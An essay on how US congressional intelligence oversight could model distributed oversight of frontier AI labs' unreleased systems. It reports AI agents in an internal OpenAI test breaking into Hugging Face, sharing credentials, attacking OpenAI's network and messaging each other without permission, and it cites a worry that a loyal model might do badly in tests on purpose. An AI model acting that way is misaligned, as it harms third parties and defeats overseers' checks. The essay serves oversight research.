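# Legislative intelligence oversight as a model for distributed oversight of frontier AI labs

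## Unreleased AI systems and the American system for overseeing secrets

Frontier AI labs are the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Before selling a new system, they use it on their own projects, and some systems never go on sale. While a system is used only inside the lab, outsiders have little reliable knowledge of what it can do, who uses it and for what.

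Legislative intelligence oversight is the American arrangement for a comparable problem. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other intelligence agencies cannot do their work in public, so Congress cannot rely on voters and journalists to watch them. Since the 1970s, Congress has spread knowledge of secret programmes among several overseers, which are people or bodies entitled to examine an activity they do not run. They include congressional committees, a small group of congressional leaders, inspectors inside the agencies, a privacy board and a court. Distributed oversight is the proposal to do something similar for AI labs. It would give several overseers who answer to different institutions insight into the same unreleased systems.

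### What happens before release

An unreleased system is an AI system that exists inside a lab but that the public cannot use. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a system for its own work, including AI research, whether or not the lab ever releases it. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count only systems available exclusively within the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that customers can use but that also write training code, generate training data or test other models inside the lab. The broader definition is better for oversight because outsiders cannot tell from a model's public release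 what it is doing in the lab's training pipeline.

Developers use models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. More recently, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published its assessment and announced that it would not make the model generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave a small number of partners access for defensive security work. Anthropic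 had also let outside testers, including government organizations, try the model, but it did so voluntarily.

An AI system used inside a lab can differ considerably from the public product of the same name. The public version is trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. Kwon and Casper note that labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Employees with the right permissions can change the internal system's standing instructions and behavioural guidelines. The system may also read the company's private code, alter experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, whereas a chatbot sold to the public cannot run code on the company's own servers.

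Companies also use AI for different work internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI generates about 90 per cent of the company's code and that Claude actively helps design its successor. Kwon and Casper conclude from this that internal use shapes everything the public later gets, which is probably the strongest reason for outsiders to care about it. Someone who examines only released products sees the results of decisions that nobody outside the company had a chance to question.

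Outsiders also learn about products once they are released, because users complain about them, researchers probe them, journalists write about them and competitors take them apart. When only employees use a system, outsiders learn mostly what the company decides to tell them. American regulators require more than voluntary disclosure in some other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. For AI, California, New York and the European Union now require labs to report on risks from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports.

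The closest thing to an inspection has been voluntary. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a research organization that tests AI models, examine their most capable internal models. Under the terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any of the companies could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out.

Some of this picture began as inference. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that there was no public evidence of what permissions labs gave their systems internally. More information came out by accident in the summer of 2026.

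### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out a long task without a person directing each step, had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agent had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had informed law enforcement. The company did not know which model the agent used, but thought it could be either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable model without safeguards.

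On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models were responsible, during an internal test of their hacking ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which drove most of the activity, was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the fullest chronology. The agents shared working Hugging Face credentials among themselves on 10 July and were running commands on its servers a day later. From 13 July they also attacked OpenAI's own network. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged odd activity on that network, and investigators connected the company's models to the Hugging Face break-in only when they followed up the alert, on 20 July. By then ten days had passed since the agents first got the credentials, and for the last four Hugging Face had been publicly asking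 who was responsible.

OpenAI had left off some of the protections in its customers' versions because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests either. The company later estimated that adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. These estimates come from OpenAI and make its products look good, though they also embarrass its research division. They still help quantify the difference between a system inside a lab and the version outside.

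It is doubtful that an outside overseer would have caught the problem. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the extent of this behavior. A member of Congress who relied on a briefing from senior management in June would probably have heard nothing about it, because an overseer who relies on executives can learn only what they know.

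Within days, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, called on Congress to hold hearings and obtain the incident reports. Branch especially wanted to know what had happened between Hugging Face repelling the intrusion and OpenAI noticing it. The August account answered much of this, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. Both the account and the investigation came out because OpenAI had agreed to them.

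Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent in the breach, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The incident is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot see into labs, but not that anyone in a lab is abusing this secrecy. Yet deliberate abuse is the danger that intelligence oversight exists to prevent. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company uses its internal AI systems to accumulate power unseen until it can disrupt democratic institutions. Charnock and colleagues mention misuse by insiders whom outsiders cannot check. For AI labs, these are possibilities to prepare for, whereas American intelligence agencies have a documented history of abusing secret powers.

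### The Church Committee and what followed

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, is a researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University centre for technology and security policy. In 2025 she told a House subcommittee that the government has a critical national security interest in protecting AI labs' trade secrets, and an equally critical one in understanding and monitoring what the labs build. Congress once had to balance the same two interests with the CIA, and for almost thirty years it mostly protected the agency's secrets and did little to monitor its work.

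Two Senate subcommittees were nominally responsible for overseeing the CIA. By the Senate's own account, they had no real authority over the agency, and their rare meetings usually included only the chairman and the CIA director. They kept no records of what the two men discussed. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service review, reports that many in Congress also thought the legislators responsible were too close to the agencies to judge them.

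In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists for more than a decade, in violation of its charter. The following month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate. The investigating committee had six Democrats and five Republicans, and is usually called the Church Committee after its chairman, Frank Church of Idaho. The House ran a parallel inquiry under Otis Pike.

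The Church Committee worked for sixteen months, with a staff that peaked at 150. It interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. President Gerald Ford had pledged the White House's cooperation. Documents sometimes arrived late, but investigators obtained the CIA's internal record of its misdeeds, nicknamed the "Family Jewels", and used it to guide their inquiry. They found that the National Security Agency had monitored wire communications to and from the United States in programmes the public had never heard of. They also documented COINTELPRO, a long-running campaign by the Federal Bureau of Investigation to disrupt and discredit people it considered a threat to the social order. Its targets included Martin Luther King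 Jr., the movement against the Vietnam War and elected officials.

The committee traced the excesses from Franklin Roosevelt's administration to the early 1970s and denied that they were the "product of any single party, administration, or man". It concluded that the main cause was that nobody had applied the Constitution's ordinary checks and balances to secret work. If it was right, electing better people would not have been enough, and the remedy had to be institutions that would keep working whoever held office.

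Some critics dismissed the inquiry as a vehicle for Church's presidential campaign, which he launched in March 1976, and others thought it damaged the agencies' security and standing. The Republican vice-chairman, John Tower, accepted that there had been excesses and that all three branches needed to be more involved. But he warned against restraining the president's discretion in national security more than necessary.

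Congress then built the present system in stages. The Senate voted 72 to 22 on 19 May 1976 to create a permanent intelligence committee (Kaiser, 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*), and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a special court to issue surveillance warrants. In 1980 Congress wrote into law the agencies' duty to keep both committees "fully and currently informed".

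Legislation of the same year also let the president tell fewer people about covert actions, which are operations abroad in which the United States hides its role. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that the president may limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert action to eight members of Congress, who became known as the Gang of Eight. The U.S. Code allows this only in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", and lets the president decide when they exist.

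The later additions also came after failures. Until 1989, the CIA had no independent inspector general to audit and investigate it from within. Congress created the post after concluding from the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to Nicaraguan rebels, that the agency had little inclination to police itself. The privacy board grew out of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations.

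| Body | Who sits on it | Whom or what it watches | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate and House intelligence committees (1976 and 1977) | Senators and representatives from both parties, with a member of the majority in the chair | The intelligence agencies, whose activities the committees also authorize each year | Their own chambers |
| Gang of Eight (1980) | The two party leaders in each chamber, plus the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee | Covert actions that the president considers too sensitive for the full committees | Nobody; the eight receive notice from the executive branch |
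| Inspectors general (at the CIA, an independent one since 1989) | One official per agency, with a staff; for the CIA, the president chooses and the Senate confirms | The agency in which the inspector general works | The head of the agency and the intelligence committees |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2004, an independent agency since 2007) | Five members, at most three from one party, whom the president chooses and the Senate confirms | Counterterrorism programmes that affect privacy and civil liberties | The president and Congress |
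| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (1978) | Eleven federal district judges whom the Chief Justice selects | Government applications for national-security surveillance | Nobody, though a court of review hears appeals |

A faction trying to control these bodies would start with how their members are chosen, which is shown in the membership column. A faction here means a group, such as a party, a president's circle or a company's leadership, that pursues its own interest against the public's. The president helps choose two of the five kinds of overseer, the parties in Congress control two more, and a single judge picks the members of the court. Anyone copying these bodies would first need to know whether any of them could stay out of one faction's control, and for how long. They would also need to know whether such bodies would work on a private company at all, since Congress does not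 authorize an AI lab's budget or confirm its chief executive, and the secrets are the lab's own property.

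## The case for several overseers, and what capture by a faction means

One of the fullest arguments for showing unreleased systems to several overseers is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

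The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, political strategy and hacking. In April 2025 that was well beyond any existing system. Claude Mythos Preview showed that the gap has since narrowed, at least in hacking. Forethought had expected companies to restrict access to advanced hacking ability, as Anthropic did with that model. Restricting access keeps the ability from criminals, but it also means fewer people have it.

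The case for several overseers rests on five premises, not all of which the report spells out:

1. Exclusive access to very capable AI gives a small group a large advantage in taking or keeping power.
2. A sole overseer is not enough, because a faction can capture it or because the overseer is itself the faction.
3. Overseers who answer to different masters tend to fail for different reasons, so they seldom all fail at once.
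4. A lab can share its secrets with several overseers without making them public.
5. Overseers who learn of an abuse will act on it.

The report offers the least support for the claims that overseers fail for different reasons and that informed overseers act. Both concern how institutions behave, so American intelligence oversight, with its fifty-year history, is a reasonable place to test them.

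### Why exclusive access matters

People plotting a coup have generally needed accomplices. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson explains that a general who attempts a coup has to convince other soldiers that it has already succeeded. He also describes a slower kind, the executive coup, in which an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains. His main example is Venezuela, where the struggle lasted years and the leader's opponents had some victories. Davidson thinks a leader with very capable AI could gain a big strategic advantage in such a struggle if the opponents had nothing similar. The leader could also replace reluctant officials with AI systems that follow instructions.

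Access could become exclusive because fewer companies can afford to compete, or because a government merges their work into one national project. It could also narrow inside a company. Managers will probably restrict dangerous abilities to a few staff, but Forethought doubts that the restrictions would bind the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity, and a head of state could do so by citing national security. Once AI does most of the research, fewer employees will need access, so fewer will be able to notice and report abuse. The leaders might also instruct a model loyal to them to do badly in outsiders' tests, to hide its abilities.

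Nobody knows how large the advantage would be. Forethought acknowledges that AI may or may not far surpass skilled humans at political strategy and persuasion. It still wants safeguards in place before AI systems are good enough to help with a coup, because a group that already had the advantage could block those safeguards.

### Whom to inform

Forethought wants labs to disclose what their AI systems can do, who uses them, for what, and with how much computing power. Labs would inform a significant number of their own employees, officials in the executive branch, expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors, and members of the legislature, "including multiple people from all major parties". Where it is safe, they would also inform academics, journalists, civil society groups and allied governments. The public would get redacted versions, and auditors would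 have enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are justified.

Forethought also wants labs to let outside bodies use the systems, so that a president or chief executive does not get far better AI advice than the people overseeing them. It recommends contracts and regulations that let outsiders veto especially dangerous projects. If a government set up a single national AI project, Forethought would put it under several public bodies, including legislative committees and courts, an arrangement close to the one Congress built for the CIA.

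Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. But they argue that a leader could not unilaterally remove some of them, including government oversight, and that others would be hard to drop once people had accepted them as sensible and undemanding. They also suspect that many leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so even modest obstacles could prevent most attempts. This last argument is more persuasive because it does not require the safeguards to withstand a leader determined to remove them. The claim about government oversight is true of a congressional committee, which a president cannot abolish, but not of an official whom the president can dismiss.

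Having a single overseer works for ordinary administration, where voters can judge the minister at the top, but it works much less well when the person at the top may be the problem and voters cannot see what that person is doing. Some theorists of public administration would still reject having several overseers. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces the conventional view to Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that democratic responsibility depends on clear lines of command. An agency with one overseer at least knows whom it must satisfy, and the public knows whom to blame.

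### Factions and the ways they capture an overseer

James Madison's *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) gives the classic definition of a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a shared passion or interest against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. Madison thought that a government could not abolish factions without abolishing liberty, so it should try to control their effects. He counted on the size of the republic to guard against a majority faction, because a large republic would contain so many different interests that few could combine. If a faction was a minority, the majority could vote it down in elections.

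But the majority has to know what the faction is doing. A president's circle or a company's leadership with a secret AI system is a minority faction whose actions voters cannot see, so someone has to monitor it on their behalf. The danger then is that the faction captures the overseer.

An overseer is captured when it serves the faction it should check. The faction may have appointed the overseer, or may be able to dismiss it, cut off its funding or control what information it receives. Sometimes the two only share a loyalty. Capture does not require bribery, and the overseer may sincerely believe it is doing its job.

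Economists have mostly studied capture by the supervised company. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) modelled a regulator who may identify with the industry, and public hearings at which advocacy groups can challenge a proposed rule. Much in their model depends on how effective those groups are as watchdogs. Advocacy groups cannot attend a hearing about a system they do not know exists, so one of the ordinary remedies for company capture is missing for unreleased AI.

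Capture by the executive can look like vigorous oversight. An agency controlled by the president might demand records from a lab and threaten it with penalties in order to make it serve the president's purposes. Anyone who looked only for leniency towards the company, the usual sign of capture, would miss this.

A political party can capture overseers whom the law keeps separate. The president cannot dismiss the chair of a Senate committee, but the chair may still protect the president's project out of party loyalty. When one party holds the White House and both chambers of Congress, the committee chairs and agency heads may all want the same thing, even though they answer to different branches under the constitution. This is a good reason to insist, as Forethought does, on informing members of every major party, since the minority has a motive to look for abuses that the majority would rather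 not find.

Resisting a faction takes insight, independence and the power to act, and an overseer can have any of these without the others. Insight is reliable knowledge of what a system can do, who uses it and for what. Independence means that no faction controls what the overseer does with that knowledge. Power to act is the ability to stop an abuse, or to alert someone who can. METR's voluntary review gave it insight into four companies' internal models, but METR could not have ordered the companies to stop using a model. A cabinet secretary might have both insight and the power to act but lack independence, because the president can dismiss them at any time.

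Even an independent overseer with insight and legal powers may do little. Amy Zegart, in the Hoover Institution's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, found that executive branch secrecy only partly explains why Congress struggles to oversee intelligence. Congress also had limited expertise and weak control over the intelligence budget. Members had blocked reforms even when they knew of the problems, because the existing arrangement helped them win re-election and protected their committees' powers. On Zegart's account, overseers can neglect their work even if no outside faction has captured them. The argument for distributed oversight assumes that informed overseers will act, and this is probably its weakest part.

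### The formal case for more than one

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau published a defence of duplication in government. He described a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned and the pilot landed by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes the paper's central claim, taken from the mathematician John von Neumann, that a system's probability of failure falls exponentially as its designers add spare parts, so unreliable parts can make up a reliable whole. Without spares, a process with 100 steps, each of which works 99 per cent of the time, succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time.

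The website Farnam Street repeats a simpler example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. If each brake circuit in a car has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, two independent circuits fail together 1 time in 100, and three fail together 1 time in 1,000.

Landau saw another benefit in duplication. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, since it would have nothing to compare its results with. For oversight, this ability to detect errors may matter as much as the arithmetic. Two committees that receive different accounts of the same AI system can discover that someone has misled at least one of them, which a single committee could not do by comparison.

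Duplication is still unpopular. Most scholars who have written about overlapping government programmes want fewer of them, according to Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011). Congress once authorized rival manufacturers to build alternative engines for the F-35 fighter, and in 2011 the House voted to stop paying for one of them. A backup looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Doran also argues that most overlap in federal programmes is accidental, because congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions each protect their own. If oversight bodies multiply in the same way, nobody will have checked that they fail independently.

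Landau's argument is about parts that break, but overseers may also be tempted to collude. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) considered self-interested regulators who will hide what they know about a company if the company makes it worth their while. The paper showed that splitting the monitoring among several such regulators can make collusion easier to prevent.

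In a simplified example with invented sums, a lab has two violations to hide. Hiding both is worth $10 million to the lab, but hiding one is worth only $2 million if the other comes out anyway. A sole regulator who finds both can ask for almost $10 million to keep quiet, so a government that wants an honest report must offer a reward of about that size. Suppose instead that two regulators each find one violation, and neither knows what the other has found. A regulator who wants to be certain that the lab will agree can then ask for only $2 million, so rewards totaling $4 million are enough to keep both honest.

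The result depends on regulators making only safe offers, which the company will accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, a regulator willing to gamble could ask for more, and two who planned a joint deal would act as a single regulator again. The model also covers only deals between regulators and the company they watch, so it doesn't address a president who can dismiss both regulators.

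### When overseers fail together

Some made-up probabilities illustrate how much that last problem matters. Suppose four overseers watch a lab, and a faction has an independent 0.3 chance of capturing each one. Its chance of capturing all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008. Now suppose there is also a 0.2 chance that one actor removes all four and installs loyal replacements. The chance of total failure rises to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.008), or about 0.21.

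| Number of overseers | Chance that all fail, if they fail independently | Chance that all fail, with a 0.2 chance that one actor removes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.20 |

After the first few overseers, adding more does almost nothing to reduce the risk of total failure. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* describes the same limit in engineering, where no amount of redundancy can push the risk of total failure below the risk of a common cause. Putting one overseer beyond the actor's reach helps much more. If the actor can remove only three of the four, and the fourth keeps its own 0.3 chance of capture, the chance of total failure drops from 0.21 to about 0.07.

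Overseers can also fail together because they share a source of information, even if nobody has bad intentions. Before the Hugging Face break-in, four overseers who relied on briefings from OpenAI's leaders would all have missed the same warning signs.

The calculation assumes that one honest overseer is enough, which is true only if any overseer can raise the alarm alone. With the same four independent overseers, the chance of failure is about 0.08 if two honest ones must act together. If three must, it is about 0.35, which is worse than relying on a single overseer. A committee that can act only by majority vote may therefore offer much less protection than its size suggests, unless members can also take some actions alone.

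### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes Sagan's reasons and adds examples. One reason is that supposedly separate safeguards often share a weakness. A DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed them all. Among guards, the shared weakness may be a colleague working with the thieves. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

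People also make less effort when they know that others are checking. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Committees, unlike brake circuits, can decide to leave the work to one another. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticized earlier studies for omitting this possibility and built a model in which agencies choose how much effort to make and may disagree with the official who gives them the task.

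Extra protection can also encourage risk, as when drivers with seat belts drive faster. A lab might run a more dangerous experiment because it trusts its overseers to catch any problem. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers are often the ones who prop open locked doors, because security gets in the way of their work. Lab researchers in a hurry could easily start bypassing logging and approval rules for the same reason.

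Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the warning but showed that the result depends heavily on Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84 per cent effective, four are about as good as one, and six are useless. If each additional guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, five guards together are about 92 per cent effective. If the reduction is 5 per cent, the force's effectiveness quickly approaches 100 per cent as guards are added. No public data showed which assumption was right.

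Bunn also pointed out that one of the extra people could be a traitor. The United States requires at least two people to be present when anyone handles a nuclear weapon, though a very small guard force might be unable to follow this rule. A lab could require two people from different teams to approve any use of a model without safeguards. Bunn recommended learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. Overseers of AI labs could run similar tests by arranging a harmless violation and recording which overseers notice it.

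### The cost in secrecy

Every additional overseer is also someone who might leak. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it that year is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 8 per cent for eight people and 33 per cent for forty. The risk also grows with time, reaching about 33 per cent for eight people who must keep the secret for five years. The history of the Gang of Eight helps to show whether real overseers leak this often.

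For an AI lab, these figures probably exaggerate the added risk of sharing. If 500 employees knew of a system and leaked at the same rate, the chance of a leak within a year would already exceed 99 per cent, and forty more people would hardly change it. Overseers also need less access than employees do. They have to know what the system can do and who is using it, but they do not need a copy of it, which is what a foreign government would most want to steal.

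Whatever the true rate of leaks, expanding oversight from eight people to forty is worth the risk only if some of the new members answer to someone the original eight do not. Thirty-two more members of the president's party would add to the chance of a leak and do little to prevent capture by the president.

### Five tests for an overseer

Factions can capture overseers, and overseers can fail together. The ways this happens raise five questions, which apply equally to a Senate committee, an inspector general and a private auditor.

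1. Who appoints it? A faction that can choose a loyal overseer has little need to put pressure on one later.
2. Who can remove it, and on what grounds? An overseer whom the president can dismiss without giving a reason may be excellent at finding waste and of no use against the president.
3. Where does its information come from? An overseer with access to staff, records and the system itself is much harder to mislead than one who hears only from executives.
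4. Who pays for it? A body that depends on the lab for fees, or on one party for its budget, can lose its staff without anyone formally dismissing it.
5. Whom can it tell? An honest overseer who may tell nobody cannot set anything in motion, however much it knows.

Comparing the answers across overseers also helps. If the president can dismiss three of a lab's overseers, those three protect against the president little better than one would.

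## The congressional intelligence committees

The two congressional intelligence committees, whose members the president cannot dismiss, have wider legal powers than the other American oversight bodies, but they have used those powers unevenly. The Senate committee carried out the most detailed investigation in its history while the agency under investigation searched the committee's computers. The House committee became so divided that its Democrats and Republicans published rival accounts of the same events.

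### The duty to inform

Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2021), the president must ensure that agencies keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities that agencies are still planning. Briefing every member of both committees is called full-committee notification. An agency does not need the members' approval to begin an activity. The same part of the U.S. Code also requires the president to report any illegal intelligence activity promptly.

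Agencies must also answer the committees' requests. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agency heads to hand over any material that either committee needs for its work, including the legal basis for an activity, but with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Another clause of the Code bars agencies from withholding information on the grounds that sharing it with the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. Agencies can still argue about how much detail the committees need and when they need it, so in practice the two sides bargain.

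Many intelligence officers have never been comfortable with congressional oversight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) describes a deep distrust of Congress within the agencies, where people assume that legislators leak information and want it for political purposes.

### Money, subpoenas and publicity

Each year the committees write a bill authorizing the agencies' activities, but the defence subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees provide the funds, which limits the intelligence committees' control over money. Intelligence makes up only about 11 per cent of the defence budget, so those subcommittees spend most of their time on other things. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended combining the powers to authorize and to fund, or creating one joint intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service reports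 that Congress did neither. Lee Hamilton, who helped lead the commission, argued that a committee without budget power lacks the clout to change an agency.

Presidents can also threaten to veto the authorization bill. In 2011 the Obama administration did so over provisions that would have given the committees sensitive information about detainees at Guantánamo Bay, and Congress substantially rewrote the provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

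Both committees can issue subpoenas, but these are difficult to enforce against officials because Congress refers criminal contempt to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The threat can still be useful. In 2009 the CIA gave Senate investigators unredacted files after the committee threatened a subpoena. A private AI lab could not claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal communications from Congress. A subpoena might therefore work better against a lab than against the CIA, unless the administration wanted to protect the lab.

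The Senate committee also has influence through confirmations. Since 2004 it has held the hearings for civilian intelligence posts that need Senate approval, so it can ask nominees for commitments before they take office.

Both committees can try to make secret information public. The Senate's procedure is in section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate committee in 1976. Members first vote that disclosure would serve the public interest. They must then consult the Senate's majority and minority leaders, a step added in 2004 according to Point of Order (2014), a blog about congressional law. Next, they notify the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing. If the president objects, the full Senate meets in closed session and can approve the disclosure, refuse it or leave the final decision to the committee.

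The House has a similar five-day procedure, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), but its committee cannot overrule a president's objection by itself. The Senate committee apparently disclosed no secrets on its own authority in its first 36 years. The House committee first used its procedure in 2018, during a partisan dispute.

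### Two committees with different rules

The Senate committee has eight members from the majority party and seven from the minority, regardless of the party balance in the Senate. The minority leader chooses the vice-chair, who takes over when the chair is absent. A 2004 reform reserved 40 per cent of the committee's staffing budget for the minority. Under the committee's 2017 rules (Congressional Record, 2017), any five members can call a meeting if the chair fails to call one within seven days of their request. The minority can therefore force a meeting without majority support, although it cannot win a vote on its own.

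The majority has usually had a larger margin on the House committee than in the Senate. It held nine of the thirteen seats in 1977 and twelve of twenty in 2012. No rule reserves the vice-chair for the minority. The Speaker, who leads the majority party, appoints the members from both parties. Because it is a select committee, House rules also let the Speaker remove members without a vote of the House.

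The House limited members of its intelligence committee to eight years of service to keep them from growing too close to the agencies. The Senate dropped its own eight-year limit in 2004 because members were leaving just as they began to understand the subject.

### The Senate's study of CIA interrogation

The CIA began detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002. For four years it briefed only the Senate committee's chair and vice-chair. Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat who later chaired the committee, said in a Senate speech that the other members learned of the programme in September 2006, a few hours before President George W. Bush told the public (Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*).

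The investigation began after the *New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, assured the committee that written cables were a more than adequate record and offered to let its staff read them. Two staff members spent many months of nights and weekends going through thousands of cables. By early 2009 they had found that the interrogations and the conditions of confinement were far harsher than the CIA had told the committee. On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review.

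The CIA would not send its files to the Senate. Instead, it leased a building in northern Virginia, installed a computer network there and hired contractors to read every page before the committee's staff could. The staff eventually received 6.2 million pages without an index. The Washington Times (2014) put the estimated cost of the inquiry at $40 million.

Republicans withdrew from the study in September 2009, arguing that it could not be fair without interviews. The month before, Attorney General Eric Holder had widened a criminal investigation to cover interrogations. CIA employees could now incriminate themselves by talking to the committee, so the agency refused to make them appear. A small group working for the Democratic majority continued the study using documents. These included transcripts of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and oral historians, according to the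 Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

On 13 December 2012 the committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican, Olympia Snowe, in favour. The study examined the cases of all 119 people known to have been in CIA custody, and disputed the agency's claims that brutal interrogations had been necessary to stop particular plots. The CIA replied six months later, accepting some findings and contesting others. Six Republican senators filed minority views, which the online archive Document Afterlives links to the published study.

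The Republicans reasonably objected that officials whom the study accused of misleading others had no chance to explain their documents to the people writing it. But waiting for the criminal investigation would have taken about three years, and cables written at the time are often better evidence than an official's later recollection. The inspector general's interviews also reduced the problem, though they could not cover questions that the Senate staff thought of only later.

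### The search of the committee's computers

The committee had agreed to work on a network run by the CIA, the agency it was investigating, on the condition that the CIA wall off the staff's files. In 2010, staff members noticed that documents they had already received were disappearing. About 920 documents or pages disappeared in all. CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. The CIA apologized, and Feinstein accepted a promise that it would not happen again.

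The later dispute concerned drafts known as the Panetta review. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, had asked his staff to summarize what the agency was giving the committee. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged serious wrongdoing, some of which the CIA later disputed in its official reply. Her staff had found copies on the network and taken part of one, with names and locations blacked out, to a Senate safe. CIA lawyers suspected her staff had obtained the drafts improperly.

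In January 2014, CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network for the drafts. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) concluded that two lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly accessed the majority staff's files. The specialists were not candid when the inspector general's office first interviewed them. After the director, John Brennan, ordered the search to stop, the agency's security office conducted its own review and read some of the Senate staff's emails.

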